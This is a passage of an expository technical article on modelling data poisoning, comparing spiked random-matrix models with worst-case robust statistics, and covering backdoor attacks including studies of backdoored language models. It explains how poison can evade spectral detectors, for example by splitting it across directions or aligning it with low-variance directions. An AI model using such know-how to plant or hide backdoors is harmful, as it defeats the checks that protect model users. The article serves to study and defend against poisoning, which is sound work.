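# Average-case spiked models and worst-case contamination models of data poisoning

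## How poisoned training data is modelled

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it broadly as an attack on the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures of computer worms. Some attackers want the model to fail on all inputs, while others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

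Two branches of mathematics deal with training data in which a small fraction is poisoned. Researchers in random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, specify the distribution of the poison explicitly, usually as a shifted Gaussian, and derive exact predictions for a typical dataset. Researchers in algorithmic robust statistics assume only a bound on the amount of poison and prove guarantees that hold whatever an adversary does within that bound. Both fields work with the covariance matrix of the data and share much of their vocabulary, so a result from one is easily mistaken for a result from the other. However, a theorem's guarantee depends on the assumed attacker and the definition of success.

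### A poisoned dataset

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoors of this kind. In one experiment, they trained a traffic-sign detector on images that included stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned images, so it would have passed a routine check. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

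CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took pictures of planes, changed one pixel near the bottom right corner to grey, labelled the results "bird" and added them to the training set. In attacks of this type, 250 altered images were enough to make the trained network assign close to 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's label. The network still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network does.

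The poison fraction, ε, is the share of the points under consideration that the attacker controls. The 250 planes make up about 5% of the bird images but only about 0.5% of the whole training set, and which figure is used can determine whether a theorem gives a meaningful guarantee. Tran and colleagues search each label separately, so their ε is about 5%.

The poisoned fraction can be far smaller for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), covers a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic in which 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The backdoor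 survived later training on clean data. For 92.7% of the trigger prompts, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

### Why a displaced group adds variance

A trained network computes a new list of numbers from an image at each layer. The list that an inner layer computes is the image's representation, a point in d-dimensional space. Let n be the number of points and γ = d/n.

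The covariance matrix Σ of these points is a d × d table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together. It also gives the spread of the data in any direction, since for a vector u of length one, uᵀΣu is the variance of the points projected onto the line along u. An eigenvector of Σ is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue equals the variance along the eigenvector, so the data spread most along the top eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue.

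Now suppose that the clean points have variance one in every direction, and that a share ε of all the points has the same spread around a different mean, at distance δ from the clean one. This δ is the mean shift, in units of the clean standard deviation. The overall mean moves by εδ towards the poison. The clean group then sits at distance εδ on one side of it and the poisoned group at distance (1−ε)δ on the other, so the variance along the line between them grows by

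(1−ε)(εδ)² + ε((1−ε)δ)² = ε(1−ε)δ².

The variance at right angles to that line does not change. The top eigenvector now points from one group to the other, and its eigenvalue is 1 + ε(1−ε)δ². An eigenvalue that stands above the rest is called a spike, and the excess, θ = ε(1−ε)δ², is its strength. If ε is 5% and δ is 5, the variance along the line more than doubles. If δ is 1, it rises by less than 5%, which would go unnoticed in a finite sample when γ is not small, because the eigenvalues of clean data already scatter.

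Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, split the covariance in the same way, into scatter within groups and scatter between them. They concluded that a realistic trigger should not produce a new outlying eigenvalue, because it alters few inputs, and each only slightly, so the between-group term hardly changes. This may seem to contradict Tran and colleagues, but their result depended on whether they analysed the images or the network's learned features. The signal was too weak to detect in the images themselves but strong in a late layer of the network. There, adding the mislabelled planes to the birds raised the largest singular value (a measure of spread along the top eigenvector) from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next one rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Their explanation is that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well. Consistent with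 this, Gu and colleagues had found that the last convolutional layer of their sign detector contained groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. δ therefore depends on what the network has learned, which the attacker has partly influenced.

### Attackers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest attacker has almost no freedom, because the analyst fixes a single poison distribution and works out its consequences. In Granziol and Flynn's regression model, the clean points are standard Gaussian, and the attacker adds the same vector to each poisoned point and flips its label. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, allow two classes and a general covariance, but also obtain a mixture of two Gaussian clouds of the same shape after a change of variables. This much structure lets them compute precise results, such as how clean accuracy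 and attack success vary with the strength of the trigger. Their attacker may vary that strength and the trigger's direction, but the poison remains a single Gaussian cloud.

Under *mean-shift contamination*, each outlier is still a random draw from the same type of distribution as the clean data, but the attacker chooses where to centre it. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) studies the Gaussian version, in which the attacker picks centres z₁, …, zₙ. Point i then comes from a Gaussian centred at the true mean μ with probability 1−ε, and from the same Gaussian shifted to zᵢ with probability ε. The outliers form a single cloud again if all the centres coincide, whereas scattered centres spread the added variance over many directions.

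*Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, drops the restriction on shape. Every point is drawn independently from the mixture (1−ε)D + εQ, where D is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution fixed in advance. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that, for two Gaussians whose means differ by an amount of order ε, an attacker can choose a Q for each that makes the two mixtures identical. No estimator can then tell which mean is the true one, so its error cannot fall below order ε, however much data it has. Under mean-shift contamination of Gaussian data, the attacker cannot make the mixtures identical in this way, and the error can go to zero. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) determine which other clean distributions allow this in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation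 with Mean-Shift Contamination*.

An *oblivious* attacker commits to the poisoning before the sample is drawn, but papers define the attacker in slightly different ways. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, by Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), the attacker chooses εn positions in the dataset and the values to put there. The clean sample is then drawn, and the chosen values overwrite whatever falls in those positions. This attacker can coordinate the poisoned points with one another. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, by Blanc and Valiant (2026), the attacker replaces the clean distribution D with another that differs from it by at most ε in the probability of any event, and the whole sample is drawn from the replacement. This attacker can thin out chosen regions of the clean data, which the first cannot, but cannot correlate the poisoned points.

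Under strong contamination, as Diakonikolas and Kane define it, an *adaptive* attacker inspects n clean points after they are drawn, then removes up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary points. The attacker can therefore delete clean points that pull the mean one way, or place the poison so that it magnifies a chance feature of the sample.

### Who moves first

Average-case models fix the distribution of the poison, and their theorems have the form "for this poison, the method succeeds with high probability". They are called average-case because the probability is taken over random draws of the clean and poisoned points. Theorems for worst-case models have the form "there is a method that succeeds with high probability for every poison", so the method is fixed first and the attacker can choose the poison in response to it.

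The achievable error depends on whether the statistician chooses a method before or after learning Q. In Huber's model, a statistician who knows Q can subtract its contribution and recover the clean mean to any accuracy, given enough data. This works for every Q, but each requires a different calculation, and no single method that has to handle all of them can get its error below order ε.

A second change of order separates the oblivious attacker from the adaptive one, and Blanc and Valiant put it into symbols. Let f(S′) be 1 if the attack succeeds on the corrupted dataset S′ and 0 if it fails. The two attackers' best chances of success are

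- oblivious: sup over corruptions of E[f(S′)],
- adaptive: E[sup over corruptions of f(S′)],

where E is the average over random samples and "sup" means the best the attacker can do. The adaptive attacker optimises inside the average, separately for each sample. A toy case shows how far apart the two can be. Let the data be a hundred fair coin flips of which the attacker controls one, and let the attack succeed if the number of heads is even. Someone who commits in advance wins half the time, whatever the choice. Someone who first sees the other ninety-nine flips always wins.

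"Oblivious" is a misleading name, because in Canonne and colleagues' definition the attacker knows the algorithm and the clean distribution, and does not know only which samples are drawn. The guarantee has to cover the most harmful corruption that this knowledge makes possible. The attacker is therefore worst-case, and a theorem about such an attacker is much stronger than a theorem about a typical Gaussian cloud.

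### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Security researchers use "adaptive" differently, to describe attacks designed with a particular defense in mind. NIST urges developers to test defenses against such attacks and notes that one team used them to circumvent thirteen published defenses. Those defenses were against manipulated inputs at test time, but the term is used the same way for poisoning. A less ambiguous name for such an attacker is *detector-aware*.

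Whether an attacker accounts for the detector is independent of whether they can see the sample. The worst-case models, from mean-shift contamination upwards, all cover a detector-aware attacker, because a guarantee for every permitted poison includes any poison chosen after reading the detector's code. Only strong contamination also lets the attacker see the sample. Tran and colleagues' experiments have the opposite combination. Their threat model gives the attacker the training data, the network's architecture and the training algorithm, but the attacks they ran used small marks (a pixel, an X or an L) with a position and colour picked at random or by hand, and none was designed to evade a spectral test. Their removal rates are good evidence about an attacker who has this access but does not take the detector into account.

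### What a theorem may promise

The weakest guarantee is to *detect* whether a dataset or model contains any poison, without having to identify the poisoned points.

Identifying the poisoned points is harder. Tran and colleagues try to do this by scoring every image of a label by its squared projection on the top eigenvector, deleting the highest-scoring images, and retraining. They delete 1.5 times as many images as the most poison they expect. NIST notes that without some further assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. The training algorithm treats a grey pixel that goes with the label "bird" as a feature, just as it does a beak. Any theorem about identification therefore has to assume something about the poison.

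A clean quantity such as the mean can be estimated accurately without first finding the poison. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that finding it is often impossible in high dimensions, even when the outliers move the mean considerably. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, a clean Gaussian point typically lies about 31.6 standard deviations from its mean. A poisoned point shifted by 3 standard deviations lies about 31.8 away, well within the ordinary scatter. Yet if 5% of the points are shifted this way in the same direction, the average moves by 0.15 standard deviations. Robust estimators limit the outliers' combined effect and may leave many of them in the data. The "robust mean testing" of Canonne and colleagues sounds like detection but belongs with estimation, because it assumes poison is present and tests whether the clean mean is zero.

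Users usually want the fourth promise, that the trained model will behave as it would have without the poison. Some of the certified defenses in NIST's survey aim at this directly. They split the training data into disjoint parts and train a model on each, so that a few poisoned points can affect only a few members of the ensemble. Accurate estimation alone does not guarantee this. Documents that make up 0.00016% of the training tokens are enough for a backdoor, but they would barely move an average unless they were extreme outliers.

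Random-matrix theorists find the exact conditions under which a spike becomes detectable, and they can also calculate how simple models behave under a given poison. Robust statisticians mostly prove bounds on estimation error. Even within a single model, poison that is easier to detect can do less damage. In the mixture that Flynn and colleagues study, a stronger training trigger moves the poisoned cloud farther from the clean one, so by the variance formula it should be easier to detect. But with the test-time trigger held fixed, the attack's success peaks at a finite training strength and then declines, while clean accuracy keeps rising.

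## The average-case view: poison as a Gaussian subpopulation

In the classic backdoor attacks, every poisoned example carries the same mark, such as a yellow sticker or a grey pixel. If a network responds to the mark similarly each time, the poisoned representations form a second cloud beside the clean one. The average-case view models both clouds as Gaussian. Clean points follow N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in every direction, and poisoned points follow N(δv, I), where v is a unit vector. These assumptions are strong, but they let us calculate, with no unknown constants, how large the shift δ must be before the poison shows in the spectrum. A closely related model also predicts how much damage the poison does.

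### From a shifted cloud to a spike

A group shifted in this way adds variance along v and none at right angles to it, so the covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = I + θvvᵀ, with θ = ε(1−ε)δ².

The poison has added θvvᵀ, a matrix of rank one, meaning that it acts along a single line.

If an attacker adds the same vector to each chosen input, the poisoned data matrix is exactly the clean matrix plus a rank-one matrix. Granziol and Flynn write this rank-one matrix as the outer product of the trigger and a vector marking the poisoned points, and use it to derive a closed-form expression for the attack's success in ridge regression. The rank-one form is only an approximation inside a deep network, because the layers do not shift every image by the same amount.

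### When the spike becomes visible

A defender cannot observe Σ and must use the sample covariance of n points. Even if all the points are clean, so that every population eigenvalue is 1, the sample eigenvalues spread out around 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread when n and d are both large and d/n is close to γ. The eigenvalues fill an interval called the bulk, which runs from (1−√γ)² to an upper edge at (1+√γ)². When γ is above 1, some eigenvalues are also exactly zero.

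Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out what happens when a few population eigenvalues differ from 1. Below a critical size they leave no trace at the top of the sample spectrum, and above it the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk. The proof covered complex-valued Gaussian data. They conjectured the same critical value for real data, and remarked that it had come out of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it yet. Jinho Baik and Jack Silverstein then found the limit of the top eigenvalue for much more general data in 2006, and Debashis Paul added the behaviour of the eigenvectors in 2007. For a single spike the results are:

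- If θ > √γ, the top sample eigenvalue tends to (1+θ)(1+γ/θ), and the squared overlap between its eigenvector and v tends to (1−γ/θ²)/(1+γ/θ).
- If θ ≤ √γ, the top sample eigenvalue tends to the bulk edge (1+√γ)², and the overlap tends to zero.

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when the eigenvector is parallel to v and 0 when the eigenvector is no better than a random guess at v.

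The missing intuition came from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, who reduced the problem to one equation. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the sample covariance of pure noise, and let v_k be the component of v along the k-th eigenvector. For Gaussian data with covariance I + θvvᵀ, a number z outside the noise spectrum is an eigenvalue of the spiked sample covariance exactly when

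Σ_k v_k² λ_k/(z − λ_k) = 1/θ.

Since v has no special relation to the noise, it spreads almost evenly over the noise eigenvectors, and each v_k² is close to 1/d. The left side is then close to an average over the bulk. This average rises as z decreases from infinity towards the edge, where z meets the largest λ_k. It reaches only 1/√γ there, because the eigenvalues thin out near the edge. If the spike is so weak that 1/θ exceeds this value, the equation has no solution above the bulk, and no eigenvalue separates. Otherwise the solution is (1+θ)(1+γ/θ).

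### A worked example

Suppose 5% of n = 5,000 points in d = 500 dimensions are poisoned. This is about the size of one CIFAR-10 label with 250 altered images, if the network represents each image by 500 numbers. Then γ = 0.1, the bulk runs from 0.47 to 1.73, and θ must exceed √0.1 ≈ 0.316. Since ε(1−ε) = 0.0475, the shift must exceed √(0.316/0.0475) ≈ 2.58 clean standard deviations.

| Mean shift δ | Spike strength θ | Population variance along v | Top sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap with v |
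|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 1.73 (the edge) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 1.99 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.19 | 2.37 | 0.86 |

At δ = 4 the top eigenvalue is clearly separated from the bulk, and its eigenvector lies about 31 degrees from v. At δ = 3 an eigenvalue still separates, even though the population variance along v is 1.43, well below the bulk edge. This happens because the top eigenvector tilts away from v towards directions where the noise happens to be large, which raises the sample variance along it to 1.76. That is only 0.03 above the edge, and with 5,000 points the top eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a test would sometimes miss it.

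At δ = 2 the top eigenvalue does not reveal the poison, but a defender who knew the direction v could easily detect it by measuring the variance along v. That variance would be 1.19 instead of 1, and the standard error of the measurement on clean data is 0.02. The threshold reflects the difficulty of finding an unknown direction in 500 dimensions, and it applies only to searches that use the top eigenvalue.

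For small ε, the critical shift is roughly γ^¼/√ε, so extra data lower it slowly. With ten times as many points and the same ε, the critical shift falls only from 2.58 to 1.45. Diluting the poison has a stronger effect, in the attacker's favor. If the defender pools all ten CIFAR-10 labels, n rises to 50,000 but ε drops to 0.5%, and the critical shift rises to about 4.5, even assuming, generously, that the ten labels share one mean. The defender therefore has a reason to search each label separately.

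Finding the direction is also easier than finding the poisoned points. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended the theory to the data matrix itself, whose top singular vectors come in pairs. One vector in the pair estimates v, and the other, which has an entry for every data point, estimates which points are poisoned. For Gaussian noise, the squared overlap between this second vector and the true list of poisoned points (centred to have mean zero) is (θ²−γ)/(θ²+θ), or 0.36 at δ = 4. As n grows with d fixed, the estimate of v becomes perfect, but the overlap with the list only rises to θ/(1+θ) = 0.43, because adding points does not reduce the noise in each point. Even a defender who knew v exactly and cut halfway between the two clouds would discard about 108 of the 4,750 clean points and keep about 6 of the 250 poisoned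 ones.

### How much damage the same poison does

Flynn and colleagues study a classifier trained on a similar mixture. Clean examples come from two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C. The attacker takes negative-class examples that make up a fraction ε of the training set, adds αv to each, where α is the trigger's strength in training, and relabels them as positive. When every example is multiplied by its label, the clean points have mean μ, the poisoned points have mean αv − μ, and both groups have covariance C.

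The classifier is a weight vector w. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with d and n growing in proportion. Two numbers then describe nearly everything of interest: w·μ measures how well the classifier has learned the real classes, and w·v how strongly it responds to the trigger. The attacker's trigger at test time has a fixed strength α_test, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large. The attack succeeds with probability

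Φ((α_test w·v − w·μ)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the classifier's output and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

For the squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class means, they show that

w·v ≈ K₁α/(K₂ + K₃α²),

where the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ do not depend on α. This expression rises at first, peaks at α = √(K₂/K₃) and then decays like 1/α. When α is small, the mark is too faint to be worth learning. When α is large, the poisoned points lie so far out along v that a tiny weight on v is enough to give them the label the attacker chose, and training has no reason to make the weight larger. The trigger at test time has not grown, so multiplying it by this tiny weight has little effect. The logistic loss leads to the same outcome by another route. It almost vanishes on points that the classifier already gets right with confidence, so distant poison exerts hardly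 any pull, and w·v falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. Meanwhile w·μ rises towards its unpoisoned value, which lowers the attack's success further.

Adding more poisoned points can weaken the attack in the same way. In the squared-loss formulas, a larger ε strengthens the response to the trigger when α is small but weakens it once α is large enough.

For the squared loss, the response at any given α is largest when the trigger direction v is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which clean data vary least. The less clean data vary along v, the less a weight on v disturbs the classifier's output on clean examples, so training suppresses it less. With the parameters of one of their synthetic experiments (300 dimensions, 5,000 points and 20% poison), the formula implies that lowering the clean variance along v from 1.8 to 0.2 makes the peak response 1.8 times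 as large and moves the peak from α ≈ 3.5 to α ≈ 2.0.

This result complicates detection. Suppose clean data have variance 0.2 along v and 1 in every other direction, and the attacker shifts 5% of the points by 1.5 along v. The variance along v rises only to about 0.31, still far below 1, so the top eigenvector of the raw covariance will not point along v. Yet the shift is 3.4 clean standard deviations, so θ = 0.53, above the threshold of the worked example. The defender must first rescale every direction by its clean variance to see the spike. That requires knowing the clean covariance or estimating it from data that may be poisoned.

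The analysis also explains why clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. With a finite sample, w contains a random error whose size is proportional to γ. A larger w·μ makes the classifier's signal larger relative to this error. In the classical limit, where n is far larger than d, the error vanishes, and the theory would then wrongly predict that accuracy levels off regardless of w·μ. For CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars, with γ ≈ 0.32, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the error accounts for about a fifth of the variance of the classifier's output.

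They checked the predictions on those two classes, with about 9,600 training images of 3,072 pixel values each. They poisoned 5% of the data, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in a corner as the trigger, and varied α from 0 to 1.5 while holding the test trigger at 0.5. They trained logistic regression on the real images and then on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance. Averaged over 25 runs, the curves for real and Gaussian data were close to each other and to the theoretical curves. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard deep network to which the theorems do not apply. As before, attack success peaked at a finite α, clean accuracy rose, and low-variance trigger directions were the most effective.

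The agreement for logistic regression is impressive because the theory had no free parameters once the means and covariance had been measured. It is good evidence that the finer details of the image distribution matter little to a linear classifier. But the experimenters inserted exactly the kind of poison that the model assumes, so the agreement is not evidence about how attackers behave. For ResNet-18, the theory matches only the shape of the results. Flynn and colleagues also restrict the theory to two classes and a uniform attack, and they propose no defense.

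### Beyond Gaussian data

Real representations are not Gaussian, and the poisoned mixture is not exactly Gaussian either. However, many large-matrix limits depend on the distribution of the entries only through its mean and variance, a property called *universality*. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) collects the results for a model in which a fixed number of coordinates carry the signal and may have any distribution with a finite fourth moment. The remaining coordinates are noise, independent of the signal and of one another, and identically distributed with mean zero and variance one. After centring and a rotation that makes v the first axis, the poisoned mixture has this form, with all the non-Gaussian behaviour in the first coordinate. The threshold, the top eigenvalue and the overlap therefore have the limits given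 above. Even if the attacker varied the size of the shift from one poisoned point to the next, the shift would affect these limits only through the resulting variance along v.

The random fluctuations around the limits do depend on the distribution. Johnstone and Yang give the variance of the top eigenvalue as the Gaussian value plus a term for the fourth cumulant of the signal, which measures how heavy its tails are. A cloud containing 5% of the points, four standard deviations away, makes a heavy tail. In the worked example at δ = 4, the standard deviation of the top eigenvalue is 0.047, against 0.032 for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The gap to the bulk edge is 0.26, so the conclusion still holds, but error bars computed from the Gaussian formula would be about a third too narrow.

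The universality theorems cover other random distributions in place of the Gaussian, but not an adversary who chooses where to place the points. Every point must be an independent draw from one distribution. The noise coordinates must also be independent of the signal, so the poisoned cloud must have the same shape as the clean one at right angles to v. An attacker violates this condition by inserting 250 identical copies of one point, or by making the poisoned cloud wider in some directions and narrower in others.

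### Independence, rank and the shape of the bulk

The derivation of the threshold uses independence because it needs v to spread evenly over the eigenvectors of the clean sample. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the added matrix is independent of the noise and that at least one of the two has no preferred orientation. In their later paper, they describe the general requirement as choosing the perturbation independently and "in a somehow 'isotropic way'".

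An attacker who has seen the clean sample can violate the assumption that v is independent of it by choosing v to be the direction in which the sample varies least. A single term from the lower end of the bulk then replaces the average over the bulk, and for Gaussian data the same kind of calculation gives a new threshold of θ = 4√γ/(1+√γ). In the worked example, this raises the critical shift from 2.58 to about 4.5, so the attack at δ = 4, which was easy to see before, would no longer produce a separate eigenvalue.

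The theory also requires the poison to occupy a small, fixed number of directions as the dimension grows. It allows for several poisoned groups, but splitting the poison this way makes it harder to detect. If the 250 poisoned points form ten groups of 25, shifted along ten perpendicular directions, each group has to move about 8 standard deviations before its spike separates from the bulk. If the number of directions grows in proportion to d, the poison changes the bulk, and the formulas for isolated spikes no longer apply.

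The assumption about the shape of the bulk may cause the most trouble in practice. The values √γ and (1+√γ)² hold for noise with equal variance in every direction. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that a threshold still exists for other noise under mild conditions, but it depends on the whole distribution of the bulk eigenvalues. In *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, a paper on privacy-preserving training, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated when directions specific to the private data stand out in a network's activations. With equal variances, a spike separated once its strength was about half the largest population variance in the bulk. When the bulk variances followed a power law, with a few large and very many small, the spike's strength had to be more than twice the largest variance.

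They also found that the threshold is optimistic for finite samples. At γ = 0.191 the theoretical threshold is θ = 0.44, and an estimate from where the simulated curves crossed agreed to within a few percent. But a detector with a safety margin against false alarms did not flag the spike until θ was near 0.96.

The idealised edge did not work on real networks. For 15 activation covariance matrices, Zhang and Wang compared the *second* eigenvalue with the edge implied by the average bulk variance. If there is only one spike, the second eigenvalue should belong to the bulk, but it was between 5.3 and 73 times the edge. On simulated data with a planted spike, the same statistic matched the edge to 1%, so the measurement was sound. They conclude that the threshold has "no calibrated null" on real activations, meaning that there is no reliable description of an ordinary spectrum. A defender who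 applied the textbook edge to such data would flag every dataset, clean or poisoned.

Large isolated eigenvalues are common in ordinary data. Baik and colleagues were motivated by examples such as 162 recordings of men pronouncing a single speech sound, whose covariance has several eigenvalues far from the rest. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that existing outliers stay where they are, and that a sufficiently strong new spike adds another. A defender with a trusted clean sample can therefore measure the usual spectrum and look for a change. Without such a sample, the defender has to decide which of several large eigenvalues belongs to the poison, and can't use the formulas to do so.

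## The worst-case view: poison can be anything

The random-matrix formulas hold for poison of a particular shape, but an attacker can choose another. Robust statisticians therefore assume nothing about the poisoned points except that they make up at most a fraction ε of the data. They still make an assumption about the clean points, usually that these are Gaussian with a known covariance, which a change of variables turns into the identity. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), the attacker examines the clean data, knows the true mean and the estimator, and may corrupt any fraction of the sample below one half. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, yet it gives a fast algorithm that estimates the clean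 mean with an error that depends on ε but not on the dimension.

### Small departures from the Gaussian

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey compared two ways of measuring the spread of a sample, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. On exactly Gaussian data, the standard deviation needs about 12% less data for the same precision. Tukey showed that this advantage disappears if two observations in a thousand come from a Gaussian three times as wide. A method that is optimal under a model can therefore be a poor choice when the model is slightly wrong.

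Tukey's outliers had a specific distribution. Four years later, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), Huber let them have any distribution and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance. That estimator lies between the mean and the median, treating points near the centre as the mean does but capping the influence of distant ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards this as the founding paper of the field because it was the first to define mathematically what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

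### Why simple estimators fail in high dimensions

A single outlier can ruin the sample mean. Among 5,000 points, one that lies 50,000 standard deviations away moves the mean by 10 standard deviations. Maximum likelihood, the standard textbook method, doesn't protect against this, because its estimate of the mean for Gaussian data is the sample mean.

In one dimension the median works well. Suppose 5% of the points are poison and the attacker puts them all far to the right. The median of the whole sample then has 0.5/0.95 = 52.6% of the clean points below it, which puts it only 0.066 standard deviations from the clean mean, no matter how far out the poison is.

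The obvious way to extend the median to d dimensions is to take it in each coordinate separately, but the error then grows with d because a poisoned point can be wrong in every coordinate at once. If the clean mean is at the origin and the attacker puts all the poison at (1, 1, …, 1), each coordinate's median moves by 0.066, so the estimate is off by 0.066√d, or about 1.5 when d = 500. In general the error is of order ε√d. Discarding distant points first does not help, because the poison and a typical clean point both lie about √500 ≈ 22.4 from the clean mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by order ε√d.

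Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median in 1975. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Because it is central in every direction, not only along the axes, its error is of order √(d/n) + ε. The first term is the sampling error that remains even with clean data. But computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, and the known exact methods take time exponential in d.

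Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that every method before 2016 either took exponential time or had an error that grew as a power of the dimension. He quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that then-recent proposals were of no practical use even for a medium-sized regression problem, with "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so".

Lai, Rao and Vempala solved the problem in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016), and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues solved it independently the same year. A follow-up paper, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), presented its estimators as an answer to Huber's complaint.

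### Harmful poison has to add variance

Both groups relied on the fact that outliers can move the mean far only if many of them err in the same direction. Suppose the poison moves the overall mean by Δ along some direction. Since the poison is only a fraction ε of the data, it must lie on average about Δ/ε away in that direction, and it then contributes at least

ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the variance there. With 5% poison, moving the mean by 0.5 requires outliers that are on average 10 standard deviations away, and these raise the variance from 1 to about 6. This is nearly the formula for the spike strength, θ = ε(1−ε)δ², with δ = Δ/ε. The difference is that here the poison does not have to form a Gaussian cloud, since an irregular shape with the same mean would only add more variance.

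The defender can therefore ignore outliers that have no common direction, because, as Diakonikolas and Kane note, their effects on the mean largely cancel.

### Stability

The argument has one gap. An adaptive attacker can also delete clean points, and deleting the extreme ones along some direction lowers the variance there, which makes room for poison. Diakonikolas and Kane close the gap with a condition on the clean sample. They call a set S of clean points with true mean μ (ε, β)-*stable* if, for every unit vector u and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1−ε of S,

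- the average of u·(x−μ) over S′ lies within β of 0,
- the average of (u·(x−μ))² over S′ lies within β²/ε of 1.

Deleting a fraction ε of a stable sample cannot change its mean or variance by much in any direction. For a very large Gaussian sample and ε = 5%, the most harmful deletions are removing the lowest 5% of the points along some direction, which raises the mean by 0.11, and removing the 5% farthest from the mean, which lowers the variance to 0.76. Such a sample is therefore (0.05, 0.11)-stable.

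For smaller ε, the points in the tail lie about √(2 log(1/ε)) from the mean, so deleting them changes the mean by order ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with high probability, a Gaussian sample of order d/ε² points is stable with a β of this size. The same holds for any distribution with identity covariance that is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

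Stability also explains why the guarantees cover an attacker who sees the sample. The argument involves chance only in the draw of the clean points. If the sample is stable, the rest of the argument holds for every possible corruption of it, including one the attacker chose after inspecting every point.

### The certificate

The central lemma bounds the error in the mean of the corrupted data using the covariance of that data, which the defender can compute. If the clean sample is (ε, β)-stable and no eigenvalue of the corrupted covariance exceeds 1+λ, then the mean of the corrupted data is within order β + √(ελ) of the true mean. For Gaussian data, this bound is of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(ελ).

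For the proof, split the corrupted data into the surviving clean points, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the poison, with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. Let D be the distance between the two means. The covariance of all the points is

Σ_T = (1−ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1−ε)(μ_c−μ_p)(μ_c−μ_p)ᵀ.

By assumption, the variance along the line joining the two means is at most 1+λ. By stability, the clean points contribute at least 1 minus a term of order β²/ε. The poison's own scatter contributes a nonnegative amount, and the gap between the means contributes ε(1−ε)D². Therefore ε(1−ε)D² is at most λ plus a term of order β²/ε, so D is at most of order √(λ/ε) + β/ε. The mean of the surviving clean points is within β of the true mean, and the poison moves the overall mean by a further εD, which gives the bound.

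The lemma holds for poison of any shape because the shape appears only in Σ_p, which can only raise the variance. Spreading the poison out therefore makes it easier to detect.

For Gaussian data with 5% poison and a very large sample, the same inequalities imply that if the top eigenvalue is at most 1.1, the mean is off by at most 0.25 standard deviations. This bound does not depend on the dimension.

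### The filter, step by step

If the top eigenvalue is too large, the defender has to remove some points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe several versions of the filter, and a simple randomised one goes as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current points. If the top eigenvalue is below 1 plus a fixed multiple of β²/ε, output the mean and stop.
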